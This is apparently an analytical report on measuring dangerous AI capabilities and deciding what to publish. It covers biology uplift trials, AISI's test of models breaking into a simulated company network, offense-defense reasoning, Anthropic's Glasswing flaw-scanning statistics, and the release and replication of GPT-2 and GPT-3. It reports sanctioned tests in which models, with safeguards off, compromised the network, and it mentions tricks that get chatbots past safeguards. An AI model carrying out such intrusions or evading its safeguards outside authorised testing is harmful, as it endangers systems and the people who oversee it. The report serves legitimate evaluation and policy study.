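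The trial is a poor guide to later models. On the DNA task, the models often gave participants wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials, errors that better models could fix. Other obstacles may last longer. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because videos show how to do the work by hand. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, and they expect people to become better at getting help from AI. But the trial was also easier than reality in some ways, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants did not have to combine the separate tasks into one project.

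On biology tasks done entirely on a computer, AI made a much larger difference. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The exception was a test of long written answers on virology, where novices with and without AI scored about the same.

Before the laboratory results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them. They were 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report these median predictions for the share of novices who would complete the core tasks:

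| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists, who knew the work best, made the least accurate forecasts. They may have forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. There were only 17 of them, though, so the ranking of the groups is uncertain.

Forecasters in the two studies erred in opposite directions. In the first, they expected AI to take years longer than it did to match experts on a test, and in the second, they expected it to help novices far more than it did. A rule such as "assume that AI will beat the experts' forecasts" would have corrected the first error but made the second worse. A lab reviewing a paper needs both kinds of forecast, because the harm depends on what a model can do and on what people manage to do with it.

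Learning the results changed the forecasters' views only a little. Of the 65 who answered a second survey, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The forecasters expected 7% of the AI group to succeed in a repeat of the trial with 2026 models, and 11% with 2030 models.

### A simulated company network

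Testers can measure danger more directly in computer security, because a model can carry out a whole attack. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, builds simulated computer networks and has models try to break into them. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives the results for AISI's hardest network so far, which imitates a company doing sensitive research. The designers planted a way into earlier networks, but not into this one.

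Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at the test. Its successor GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. The median successful run cost $429 for GPT-6 Astra and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that a mistake in setting up a router gave the models more access than AISI intended, letting them reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards and some of Windows' defences, and no human defenders were watching. The result therefore doesn't show that the models could break into a well-run company. But if all three models faced the same network, the setup error doesn't explain why GPT-5.6 Sol failed where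 its successors succeeded.

AISI had spent five months on the network, and its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected it to hold for much longer. The institute had also underestimated how quickly models were improving in general. It measures the length of a security task by the time a human expert would need, and tracks the length that models can complete reliably. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every eight months, or grew nearly threefold a year. By February 2026 it had cut the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth a year. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that newer models then surpassed the projections again.

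As with GPT-3's arithmetic, all-or-nothing scoring can exaggerate how much a model has improved. If an attack took 30 steps and a single mistake ended it, a model that improved from 80% to 98% reliability on each step would go from succeeding about once in 800 attempts to succeeding more than half the time. Real models can retry a failed step, so these numbers are only illustrative.

Tests with many separate problems show a more gradual, though still large, improvement. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security firm Irregular, compares the same two generations of model on finding flaws in real software and hardware. The success rate rose from 14% to 63% on problems the firm had labelled easy and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any in the top tier. The older model did no better on the easy problems than on the hard ones, which suggests that people are not very good at judging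 what a model will find difficult.

### Testing as early warning

These results make it doubtful that regular testing will give much warning of a sudden change. If a model fails a test completely, testers can't tell from the score whether the next model will fail too.

Anthropic's biology tests for Claude Mythos 5.2, a model released in November 2026, used finer scales. Teams of specialists used the model on research problems, including one about viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that the same work would have taken 15 working days without it, compared with 8.4 for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. No team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic decided that the model had not reached its second, higher threshold for biological risk.

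Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with that decision but had doubts about how Anthropic reached it, complaining that nobody outside the company could tell what higher score would have crossed the threshold. Mowshowitz also expects someone will eventually find a way around the weaknesses that hold these models back, and wrote, "I am not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance."

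A steady rise in scores is good evidence about the next small improvement, but scores depend on how people use the model as well as on the model itself. AISI noted that better supporting software, a larger budget or a person guiding the model could have improved the model's results. A test therefore shows the least that a model can do, and someone may get more out of the same weights months later. Tests also don't always leave much time to act. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, and OpenAI launched it days later, having itself rated the model's cyber abilities "Critical".

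Even so, testers have a large advantage over someone reviewing a paper, because they can experiment on a particular model. They can run it 12 times and count the successes, compare it with its predecessor, or give it to half of a group of novices and see which half does better. If the result is alarming, the developer can withhold the model's weights or limit access to it.

Unlike a trained model, a method has no single level of ability or danger to measure. The same method produced a GPT-3 model that could add reliably and a smaller one that could not. How dangerous a method is depends on how much computing power and data somebody uses, and on what other people invent to go with it. A lab can reduce the uncertainty by training models of several sizes and extending the trend, but only over the range where the trend holds.

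GPT-5.6 Sol's score of zero on AISI's network correctly measured what that model could do under those conditions. But someone deciding whether to publish how OpenAI trained it would have needed to know what a larger model trained the same way could do, and no amount of testing on Sol could have shown that.

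## Does publication help attackers or defenders more?

Even when a lab can foresee how people might misuse a finding, publishing it may also help those who have to stop them. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, then at the University of Oxford, set out a way to compare how much publication helps each side. They count only effects on deliberate misuse, leaving out faster AI progress and ordinary benefits of science such as economic growth. A finding that mostly helps attackers may therefore still be worth publishing.

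To illustrate their factors, suppose a university group works out how to copy anyone's voice from a ten-second recording. Fraudsters would have an obvious use for this. By 2019, criminals had already used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice on the phone.

### What attackers gain

Publication gives attackers nothing new if they would have got the knowledge anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe call this counterfactual possession. A fraud gang is unlikely to employ speech researchers, so it probably wouldn't discover the voice-copying method itself. It might still get the method from someone who did, since one capable criminal can sell a working tool to hundreds of others. An intelligence service may have its own researchers and learn little from the paper. But there are more weak attackers than strong ones, and even an organisation that can rebuild a model from a paper might never have had the idea.

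Attackers also have to be able to understand and apply what they read. The gang has to find the paper, turn it into software and collect enough speech to train a model. If the university group also releases a trained model, the gang can skip most of that work. Even the defensive parts of a paper can help attackers, because a forger who reads about the faint flaws that give a copied voice away learns what to remove.

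### What defenders gain

The same two factors apply to defenders, in this case banks, telephone companies and anyone who answers a call. A large telephone company may have speech researchers who would have found the method anyway. Banks already know that criminals can fake voices, so as a warning the paper mainly adds that ten seconds of recording is enough. A warning is more useful in a field with many hidden weaknesses, where defenders don't know which one to look at. A bank could also use the paper to build a detector, but most people who answer a telephone could not.

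The paper then has to lead to a defence that works and that people adopt. It might draw several university groups into research on detecting copied voices. However, the attack exploits people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which is useful and deeply ingrained. A detector would have to listen to private calls and use a lot of computing power, and it would sometimes flag real people. A simpler defence is to ring back on a familiar number before sending money. A company can require its finance department to do this, but families would have to adopt the practice voluntarily.

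On these assumptions, publishing the full method would help attackers more than defenders, while a short warning about the ten seconds would still give defenders much of the benefit. If criminals could already buy a tool that did the same thing, the paper would add little to their abilities, and the research on detection might make publication more useful to defenders than to attackers.

### The Goldilocks zone

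The attackers who gain most from a publication can use the finding but could not have discovered it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone". A simple formula shows why it lies in the middle. Let *d* be the chance that an attacker would have discovered the method alone, and *a* the chance that an attacker who hadn't discovered it could apply it after reading the paper. Publication then raises the attacker's chance of having a working method by *a*(1 − *d*). With invented numbers for the voice example:

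| Attacker | Could apply the paper (*a*) | Would discover it alone (*d*) | Gain from publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lone fraudster who can't program | 2% | 0% | 2 points |
| Gang with a good programmer | 60% | 5% | 57 points |
| Intelligence service | 100% | 90% | 10 points |

Which attackers benefit depends on what a lab releases. A new insight is most useful to skilled groups that narrowly missed discovering it. If only a handful of the world's best scientists could have had the idea, nearly every skilled group gains from reading it. Code mainly helps less skilled attackers, because experts can write their own from the paper. Weights help people who can't afford to train the model. Attackers with almost no skill benefit from ready-made tools, such as a program for breaking into a computer.

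Withholding only the weights therefore excludes fewer attackers when training costs less. A $50 million training run is too expensive for nearly all criminals, but almost any organised group could pay $35,000.

### Software flaws and other weaknesses

Researchers who find a flaw in software usually warn its maker privately and publish the details later. Shevlane and Dafoe think this practice often improves security. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and many computers install it automatically. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding the flaw themselves, so keeping it secret gives less protection.

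Other fields lack one or more of these advantages. In 2003 a computer security researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from a single ordinary key. The only complete remedy was for owners to give up the convenience of master keys and replace their locks by hand. Locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible. Nuclear engineering differs from software even more, because the design of a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone build a stronger bunker.

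Shevlane and Dafoe think much of AI is more like locks, which are hard to fix after a flaw is published, than like software, because AI can imitate people in settings that rely on trust between them. They tentatively conclude that publication makes misuse worse in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security. They base this on argument and examples, not a count of cases, and the conclusion depends on what attackers use AI for. For example, when a trick gets a chatbot to ignore its safeguards, the company that runs the chatbot can update it for every user at once, much like a software maker.

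### The case for giving defenders the tools

After OpenAI withheld the largest version of GPT-2 in February 2019, several teams released similar text generators and argued that defenders needed them. In *Defending Against Neural Fake News*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) built Grover, a model that writes a news article to fit a given headline, author, date and website. They had people rate the trustworthiness of propaganda on a scale up to 3. The human-written originals scored 2.19, and Grover's rewrites scored 2.42.

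Grover could also detect fakes. After training on 5,000 articles it had generated, it distinguished machine-written news from human-written news with 92% accuracy, compared with 73% for the best other detectors. Zellers and colleagues concluded that releasing generators is "critical", because otherwise people would have little defence against anyone who built one in private.

In The Gradient's *Why We Released Grover*, Rowan Zellers also argued that the largest Grover had cost only $35,000 to train, so serious propagandists could afford to train a bigger model and probably wouldn't bother with Grover. The team published its code and the smaller models, but at first it shared the largest model's weights only with research teams that applied, more than 30 of them.

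Richard Socher, then chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, had criticised OpenAI's delay, arguing that such models were not dangerous. In September 2019 Salesforce released CTRL, a text generator slightly larger than GPT-2, along with its weights. By then Socher accepted that there were dangers, but saw them as a reason for openness. Salesforce's *Introducing a Conditional Transformer Language Model for Controllable Generation* compares CTRL to the tools of information security research, which researchers need to expose and prevent misuse. Socher and four colleagues write in *CTRL* (2019) that they had outside experts review the release, tried to imagine malicious uses, and attached a code of conduct, which they admitted had no legal force.

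Grover's headline figures overstate the case for release. The 92% came from a detector with 1.5 billion weights, about four times as many as its largest rival had. When Zellers and colleagues compared detectors with about 350 million weights on articles from the largest Grover, the Grover detector scored 79.5% and one based on GPT-2 scored 70.1%, where guessing would score 50%. Part of the advantage therefore came from size, which matters because Zellers expected serious attackers to train larger models than defenders had.

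Another of their experiments suggests that defenders can get much of the benefit of a release from a smaller model, without anyone releasing the most capable one. A detector trained on only a few articles from the largest Grover model did no better than guessing. Adding articles from the next-largest model raised its accuracy to about 78%.

Shevlane and Dafoe see a problem with relying on detectors, which is that attackers can train their models or filter their output to get past them. When Grover's team discarded the articles that its detector caught, the remaining ones were harder to detect, unless the detector was also trained on many of them. Anyone with a copy of the detector can filter articles the same way.

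Defenders may also choose not to use a detector they have, because of cost, privacy or false alarms. False alarms are the base-rate problem again. If 1% of the articles on a website are machine-written, and a detector correctly classifies 92% of both machine-written and human-written articles, about nine in ten of the articles it flags are human-written. The project web page for the University of Washington's *Grover* (2019) calls the model "not a panacea" and warns that it might do worse in practice.

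Large platforms such as Facebook could have built their own detectors, so publishing Grover may have helped them least. Smaller sites and independent researchers had more to gain, but the researchers could already apply for the weights. Zellers still disliked this arrangement, because vetting applicants took time and the team had made up the rules alone. Another group with a larger generator might choose different rules.

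### "Someone else will publish it anyway"

Shevlane and Dafoe suggest that researchers deciding whether to publish a finding ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" They advise against considering researchers' common argument that withholding a finding is pointless because another group will soon publish it.

Suppose ten groups are about to discover the voice-copying method. If each one publishes because it expects the others to, the method becomes public even if all ten would rather it didn't. If all ten follow a rule against publishing, the method stays in their laboratories. The framework can count independent discovery by attackers but ignore publication by colleagues because only colleagues might follow such a rule.

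The advice works poorly when some groups won't follow the rule. If each of the ten has a 90% chance of complying, and they decide independently, the chance that all ten comply is only 35%. In the other 65% of cases the method comes out anyway, and the groups that kept quiet have only delayed it. In 1939, Joliot's refusal in Paris was enough on its own to defeat Szilard's pact.

A delay can still be valuable, but to know how valuable, a group has to estimate when somebody else would publish, which the advice tells it to ignore. Keeping quiet is worthwhile if a rival will publish in six months and banks need three months to prepare, but probably not if the rival will publish next week.

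Shevlane and Dafoe also want researchers to disregard the argument that a paper adds only a little to existing work. This is sensible for a series of small steps, since a shared rule can change what other groups publish later. It is less sensible when the dangerous part is already in print, because attackers have already read it.

Someone would also have to write a rule for the whole field and persuade others to adopt it. The Gradient article suggests that other researchers could study the code of a smaller model, and reviewers would then vote on whether to release the full weights. The vote would bind only the groups that agreed to take part.

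### Finding and fixing flaws in 2026

Project Glasswing tested the software analogy in 2026, under conditions that should have favoured defenders. In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave early access to organisations that maintain important software, but did not make the model generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* describes the aim as giving defenders a head start. Anthropic still published a 244-page description of the model's abilities, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. The programmer Simon Willison considered the risks credible and called the extra time for trusted teams "a reasonable trade-off".

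Anthropic also used its models to scan open-source software, which anyone can inspect and volunteers often maintain. It keeps a public dashboard of the results (Anthropic, 2026), and a message archived by Openwall (2026) preserves the figures for May. The last two rows below follow from the first two.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
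| Of these, patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between the two dates, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about three, so the backlog tripled even though the share of flaws patched doubled.

The security firm VulnCheck published a less favorable count in November. It found 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, a fixed share of about 4% (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, explains that the 217 are entries with the status "fixed", while the 629 include every flaw for which maintainers have released a patch, whether or not they answered the report. The larger number is therefore a better measure of repairs. Cornelißen also notes that VulnCheck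 sells data on software flaws, and that neither count includes flaws that companies such as Microsoft find and patch in their own products.

Many of the reports were also recent, which gave maintainers little time to deal with them. The number of reported flaws in the ledger more than doubled between early September and early November, but VulnCheck found that the number marked as fixed rose only from 202 to 217.

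People are the bottleneck at each stage. Anthropic's models had produced 37,966 possible flaws by November, and outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and judged 94% of those to be real. In October Anthropic began letting maintainers choose to receive reports without this review, which saves the reviewers' work but takes more of the maintainers' time. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, examined 34 reports and found that 19 were not security flaws and six were minor. Nine were still awaiting a decision. One project is too small a sample to judge how accurate the reports are in general, but Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found a related problem across the ledger. Claude had rated 91.5% of flaws as high or critical in severity, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3% of the same flaws.

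AI may eventually speed up the repairs too. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to patch six serious, complex flaws (*Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*). The models seldom closed every route to an attack without changing how the program behaved. Ordinary flaws may be easier to patch, and later models may do better.

Large companies have coped better than volunteers, as the framework would predict given that they have paid staff who control the software. According to Anthropic, one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times as many patches as usual. The Next Web reports that Oracle moved from quarterly to monthly patches.

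So far attackers have made little use of these flaws. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) lists 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited two. This is somewhat reassuring about flaws whose details are public, but we can't infer from it what attackers would do with the thousands that are still private. Other people do find the same flaws. Maintainers had patched 18 of the flaws in the September ledger before Anthropic reported them. More than 1,600 entries are now marked as duplicates, and VulnCheck suspects that others found many of these while the reports waited.

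The 2020 comparison assumed that programmers could patch a flaw within weeks. That assumption is reasonable when researchers report one flaw at a time. When a model finds thousands, publishing each one after a fixed delay would expose many that nobody has had time to fix. Some flaws, such as the cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding, take longer to repair even when there are few of them, because users may have to replace a whole algorithm.

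Security Affairs quotes Anthropic as predicting that many other developers would soon have models as capable as Mythos Preview. Publishing how to train such a model would make that happen sooner and let both attackers and defenders find more flaws, but the volunteers who write the patches would have no more time to fix those flaws.

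## What happened when GPT-2 and GPT-3 were held back but their methods published?

OpenAI withheld the weights of two language models, GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-3 in 2020, but published papers on how it built them. Other people then built similar models. The time and money they needed give a fairly good idea of who couldn't get such a model while the weights were withheld.

### The staged release of GPT-2

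GPT-2 learned by predicting the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. Given an opening line, it could continue in the same style for a page or more. It sometimes repeated itself or described impossible events, such as fires burning under water. Even on subjects common in its training text, such as Brexit, only about half of its outputs were reasonable.

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019, in *Better language models and their implications*. The company feared that people would use such models to write misleading news, spam and phishing messages, impersonate others online, and fill social media with abusive or fake posts. It published a technical paper, a much smaller version of the model, and code for generating text, but withheld the full model's weights, the training data and the training code.

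OpenAI wrote that some researchers already had the technical capacity to reproduce GPT-2 and release it themselves. It withheld the model to limit how many organisations did so at first, and to give the field more time to discuss the consequences.

Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, reported that academics who study language processing reacted mostly negatively to OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-2. Some thought the model was nothing special and that OpenAI only wanted media attention. Jack Clark, one of the seven people who signed the announcement, recalled five years later that critics had seen the decision as strange marketing for a trinket, an offence against academic norms, or the work of clueless young people (Clark, 2024, *Import AI 375*).

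In May 2019 OpenAI decided to release GPT-2 in stages, with each version larger than the last. The credibility scores below, out of 10, come from a Cornell University survey of people who read text from three of the four versions.

| Date in 2019 | Largest version released | Credibility of its text | Released alongside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million weights | – | Technical paper, code for generating text |
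| May | 355 million | 6.07 | Sample texts from all four versions |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 | Report on the release, a standard agreement for sharing models |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 | A detector for GPT-2's text |

(OpenAI at first gave the sizes of the two smallest versions as 117 and 345 million, and OpenAI later put this down to a counting error. The November date comes from Synced (2019).)

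OpenAI gave selected research groups early access to the larger versions of GPT-2. One group, at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, fine-tuned the model on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist writing, and showed that it could then produce propaganda for each cause. OpenAI released the full model anyway, partly because readers found its text only slightly more credible than text from the 774-million-parameter version.

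By then the full GPT-2 model was no longer unusual. NVIDIA had trained a similar model more than five times as large by August. Salesforce released CTRL in September, and in October Google released the weights of T5, which had 11 billion parameters. OpenAI acknowledged that others had published larger models since August, but it completed its planned releases to give developers one full example of a staged release.

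### Two copies by students

Connor Leahy, a computer science undergraduate in Munich, spent about 200 hours making a copy of GPT-2, mostly in April and May 2019. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, he says that Google let him use its specialised chips for free through a programme for researchers. He paid €600 to €800 for cloud services. The last training run took about a week on a machine more powerful than OpenAI's. Leahy planned to release the weights on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to.

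Leahy's copy was much worse than the original GPT-2. Researchers often compare language models by their perplexity, which measures how poorly they predict a text. If a model gives the correct next words an average probability of *p* (a geometric mean), its perplexity is 1/*p*, so lower is better. On LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, GPT-2 had a perplexity of 8.63, so it gave the right word an average probability of about 12%. The copy had a perplexity of 109.47, which corresponds to a probability of less than 1%. It also did worse on two other collections of text, scoring 43.79 against GPT-2's 18.67 on one and 202.29 against 36.51 on the other.

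Leahy had at least as much hardware as OpenAI, so he attributed the gap to differences in his training setup and hyperparameters. After reading OpenAI's paper, he was still unsure how quickly to change the size of the adjustments during training, and how to use dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network. He had also collected his own data and used a different training algorithm, because the usual one needed more memory than he had. In *Addendum*, he writes that he believed he had found the faults and could easily fix them. He chose not to release even the flawed copy, partly because someone might use it as a shortcut to a better one.

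So OpenAI had not published its complete method, and the gaps kept Leahy from making a good copy on his first attempt. They did not hold others back for long. In August 2019, soon after OpenAI released its 774-million-parameter version, two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released the weights of a full-size copy. Neither had worked on language models before. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues estimated in *OpenGPT-2* that training took about $50,000 of cloud computing, which Google again provided for free. Their model's perplexity was similar to GPT-2's on most of the texts they tried.

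Gokaslan and Cohen, the two students who reproduced OpenAI's model, got the missing settings from the published code of Grover, the news generator described earlier. Grover was built much like GPT-2, and its team had also withheld its largest model. The students adapted Grover's code, changed the hyperparameters very little, and collected training data with a modified version of a program that others had written.

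AVID (2023), a database of weaknesses in AI systems, lists the Brown copy as proof that a malicious person with enough skill and computing power could have done the same. This seems right, though a criminal would probably have had to find the $50,000 for computing power themselves, since sponsors are unlikely to pay for an openly criminal project. But Google's programme didn't screen applicants strictly, and Leahy was grateful that it had asked him for no formal qualifications.

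By August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. None had yet released a full-size version, and two other teams had copied the staged approach. Some capable people therefore followed OpenAI's example and held back for about six months, until the students at Brown released a full-size model.

### Why so little misuse appeared

In its November 2019 post, OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had found people discussing GPT-2 as a tool for spam and phishing, but no code or instructions for this and no actual cases. It conceded that it could not know about every threat. Spammers have no reason to say which software they use, so a few dozen might easily have used GPT-2 unnoticed, though a large campaign would have been harder to miss.

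OpenAI may have raised a false alarm, its delay may have worked, or GPT-2 may have been too weak for criminals to bother with. If the delay prevented harm, misuse should have risen once the full weights were public, in August or November 2019. If the alarm was false, the harms should not have appeared with later models either. If GPT-2 was too weak, the harms should have stayed rare after its release and appeared when better models arrived.

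Clark's account fits the last of these best. He wrote in 2024 that all the harms on OpenAI's list had occurred, but mostly with much better systems that came out far later, and that they had so far mattered less than he expected. OpenAI had not listed the most disruptive use of language models, which was mass-producing poor-quality web pages for money.

The staged release also gives some direct evidence that GPT-2 was a weak tool for propaganda. In another Cornell study, 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. But a person had generated GPT-2's articles and picked which ones to show readers, as OpenAI explained in August. A propagandist would have needed someone to do the same, which reduces the labour saved. From August, an operation that wanted cheap propaganda could also have downloaded the 774-million-parameter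 version, whose text readers found almost as credible as the full model's.

Clark suggests that the lack of misuse was also due to the model being hard to use. He and his colleagues had imagined what an "evil OpenAI" would do with GPT-2, but very few groups resemble OpenAI. In his view, disruptive uses of AI spread when products such as ChatGPT made the technology very easy to use. This can't be the whole explanation, because from May 2019 a website called Talk to Transformer let anyone try the released versions of GPT-2 in a browser. Still, Clark's explanation suggests that the skilled attackers in the "Goldilocks zone", who gain most from a publication, were fewer than OpenAI had assumed.

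The delay may still have done some good by giving people time to prepare. Alongside the full model, OpenAI released a detector that caught about 95% of the model's text. But the company had estimated in August that a detector would need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate for everyday use, so this preparation fell short. Researchers also got practice in deciding how to release a model, which is useful even if this model was harmless.

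GPT-2 was probably too weak to do much harm in 2019, and OpenAI was right about the kinds of misuse but wrong about when they would come. The evidence is far from complete, since Clark gave no count of misuse before and after each release and was judging his own forecast. He now thinks people who understand a technology well can often predict how it will be used, but have a poor record of predicting when those uses will come, on what scale, and how much harm they will do.

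He also suspects that the delay led to more copies, because other developers saw OpenAI break with a norm and wanted to prove it wrong. That is plausible, since Gokaslan and Cohen introduced their model as a response to OpenAI's decision. But even if an ordinary release in February had led to fewer copies, it would not have reduced access, because everyone would have had the weights at once. For acceleration risk, the more important side effect is that people who build a copy learn how to train large models, which they would not learn from downloading one.

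### The price of a GPT-2 in 2026

Withholding GPT-2's weights could only have worked for a while, because the cost of training a similar model kept falling. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, put the original cost at about $43,000, based on 32 of Google's chips running for 168 hours at $8 per chip per hour. In January 2026 he trained a model that slightly outperformed GPT-2 for $73. It took about three hours on eight Nvidia H100 chips, which together rent for about $24 an hour. In *Beating GPT-2 for <<$100*, he calculates that the cost fell about 600-fold in seven years, to roughly 40% of its previous level each year.

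His program is public and about a thousand lines long. Other people have helped speed it up, and the project ranks the fastest runs. The record on nanochat's list fell from 3.04 hours at the end of January to 2.76 a week later, and in March a change of training data cut it to 2.02. At the same rental price, a run of that length costs less than $50.

The comparison rests on a score called CORE, which combines 22 tests, according to a summary by Karpathy that Willison (2026) reproduced. A model that matches GPT-2 on this score may not write equally persuasive fake news. The $73 excludes the cost of the experiments that led to the current program, but someone who copies the program doesn't have to pay for those.

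At Karpathy's average rate, the cost of training a GPT-2 would have halved during the nine months of the staged release. A developer who relies on high training costs to keep others from reproducing a model therefore has to ask how long those costs will stay high. By 2024, Clark's rough estimate for training a GPT-2 had fallen to between $250 and $500, and he wrote that nobody can control a technology that gets more than a hundred times cheaper in half a decade.

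### GPT-3 and its successors elsewhere

GPT-3 was harder to copy because it had 175 billion weights, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. In May 2020 OpenAI published a paper with the architecture and hyperparameters, but not the weights or the training code. It then gave people access to the model through an online service and set the terms of use.

Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (2022), by Ben Cottier, is the most detailed account of what followed. It covers GPT-3 and eight similar models. Many of the figures are Cottier's own best guesses, some based on conversations with people at the labs. Where a range is given here in brackets, he was 90% confident that the true value lay within it.

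DeepMind, an AI lab owned by Google's parent company, finished training a better model, Gopher, in December 2020, within seven months of the GPT-3 paper. It published a paper about Gopher a year later.

People outside the leading labs waited much longer for a model they could download. In February 2022 EleutherAI, a group of mostly part-time volunteers who had set out to replicate GPT-3, released GPT-NeoX-20B, which had about a ninth as many weights. In May 2022, 23 months after the GPT-3 paper, Meta released OPT-175B, which it had built to match GPT-3, but researchers needed Meta's approval to download the weights. That summer BigScience, an international research project, released BLOOM, a model about the size of GPT-3 that anyone could download. French research agencies had contributed computing worth €3 million to the project.

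Cottier's estimates show how much easier the task had become for Meta:

| | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Final training run | $12 million ($5–33 million) | $1.7 million ($1.5–2.3 million) |
| All computing, including experiments and failed runs | $49 million ($15–130 million) | $6 million ($4–10 million) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

Much of the saving came from better hardware. Meta trained OPT-175B on Nvidia's A100 chip, which is up to six times as efficient as the chip OpenAI used.

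The 23-month figure assumes that OPT-175B was GPT-3's equal. Cottier treated it as equal under a definition that requires a copy's scores to be within 2% of the original's. Others object that OPT-175B was weaker, which would mean that an open equivalent took longer. Cottier was 90% confident that by mid-November 2022, nearly 30 months after GPT-3's paper, nobody had released a model that was uncontroversially better than GPT-3 and that anyone could download immediately. The closest candidate was GLM-130B, which Tsinghua University and a Chinese start-up had announced in August.

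Another objection is that the wait could have been shorter. Cottier counts EleutherAI's project as an unsuccessful replication attempt, but EleutherAI chose to stop early, at 20 billion weights, so the project doesn't show how long a determined group of volunteers would have needed to produce a full-size copy. Because there were only two explicit attempts to replicate GPT-3, a single decision by either team could have changed the figure by many months.

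### What the published settings saved

A developer who doesn't know the right hyperparameters has to search for them, usually by training smaller models with different settings and comparing the results. Cottier estimated that publishing all the hyperparameters of a model like GPT-3 saves a copier 8% of the total computing cost (1% to 20%), or $440,000 ($68,000 to $1.6 million).

If $440,000 is 8% of the total, the whole project would cost about $5.5 million, close to the $6 million he estimated for OPT-175B. On a project of that size, a 1% saving would be $55,000 and a 20% saving would be $1.1 million. His dollar range extends higher than that because the total cost is also uncertain.

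An 8% discount is unlikely to have decided whether Meta went ahead, because a group that can raise $5 million for computing can often raise $5.5 million. A later general finding about efficient training could also save a copier far more than knowing OpenAI's exact settings. In 2022 DeepMind published new rules for balancing the size of a model against the amount of text it learns from. Cottier estimates that following them cuts the cost of producing a model as good as GPT-3 to about a third.

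Published hyperparameters mattered more to a group with little money. EleutherAI based its hyperparameters on GPT-3's because it could not afford to search for its own at that scale, and Cottier thinks this saved about two weeks (zero to six). Leahy's experience with GPT-2 also suggests that the average saving in computing may understate the benefit, because someone who guesses a hyperparameter wrongly can finish a whole training run and end up with a poor model.

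The missing code probably caused longer delays than missing settings would have. Cottier guessed that GPT-3's training code would have saved EleutherAI two months (one to six months), but would have saved Meta only two weeks (one to six weeks) because its engineers were more experienced. Assembling its own training data delayed EleutherAI by about another four weeks (one to ten weeks).

Other companies filled part of this gap. NVIDIA published Megatron-LM, its code for training large language models, but not the weights of the model it had trained with that code. NVIDIA sells the chips that most developers use, so it suited its business to publish code that helped customers use them. Meta, EleutherAI and BigScience built on Megatron-LM. Gokaslan told Toby Shevlane that with this code and enough money, a high school student could train a model like GPT-2. Cottier calls the process a diffusion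 cascade, in which the spread of tools, data and smaller models makes it easier to reproduce a closed large model.

He also asked why companies that withheld weights and code kept publishing their settings, even though this helped their competitors. His best guess is that the details made their results more credible and helped them recruit. Leading researchers gain prestige when others can check and reproduce their work, so they prefer employers who let them publish those details.

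### Publicity as the main accelerant

Cottier judged that publicity about what GPT-3 could do sped up the development of similar models more than any other factor, including donated computing power and open-source software.

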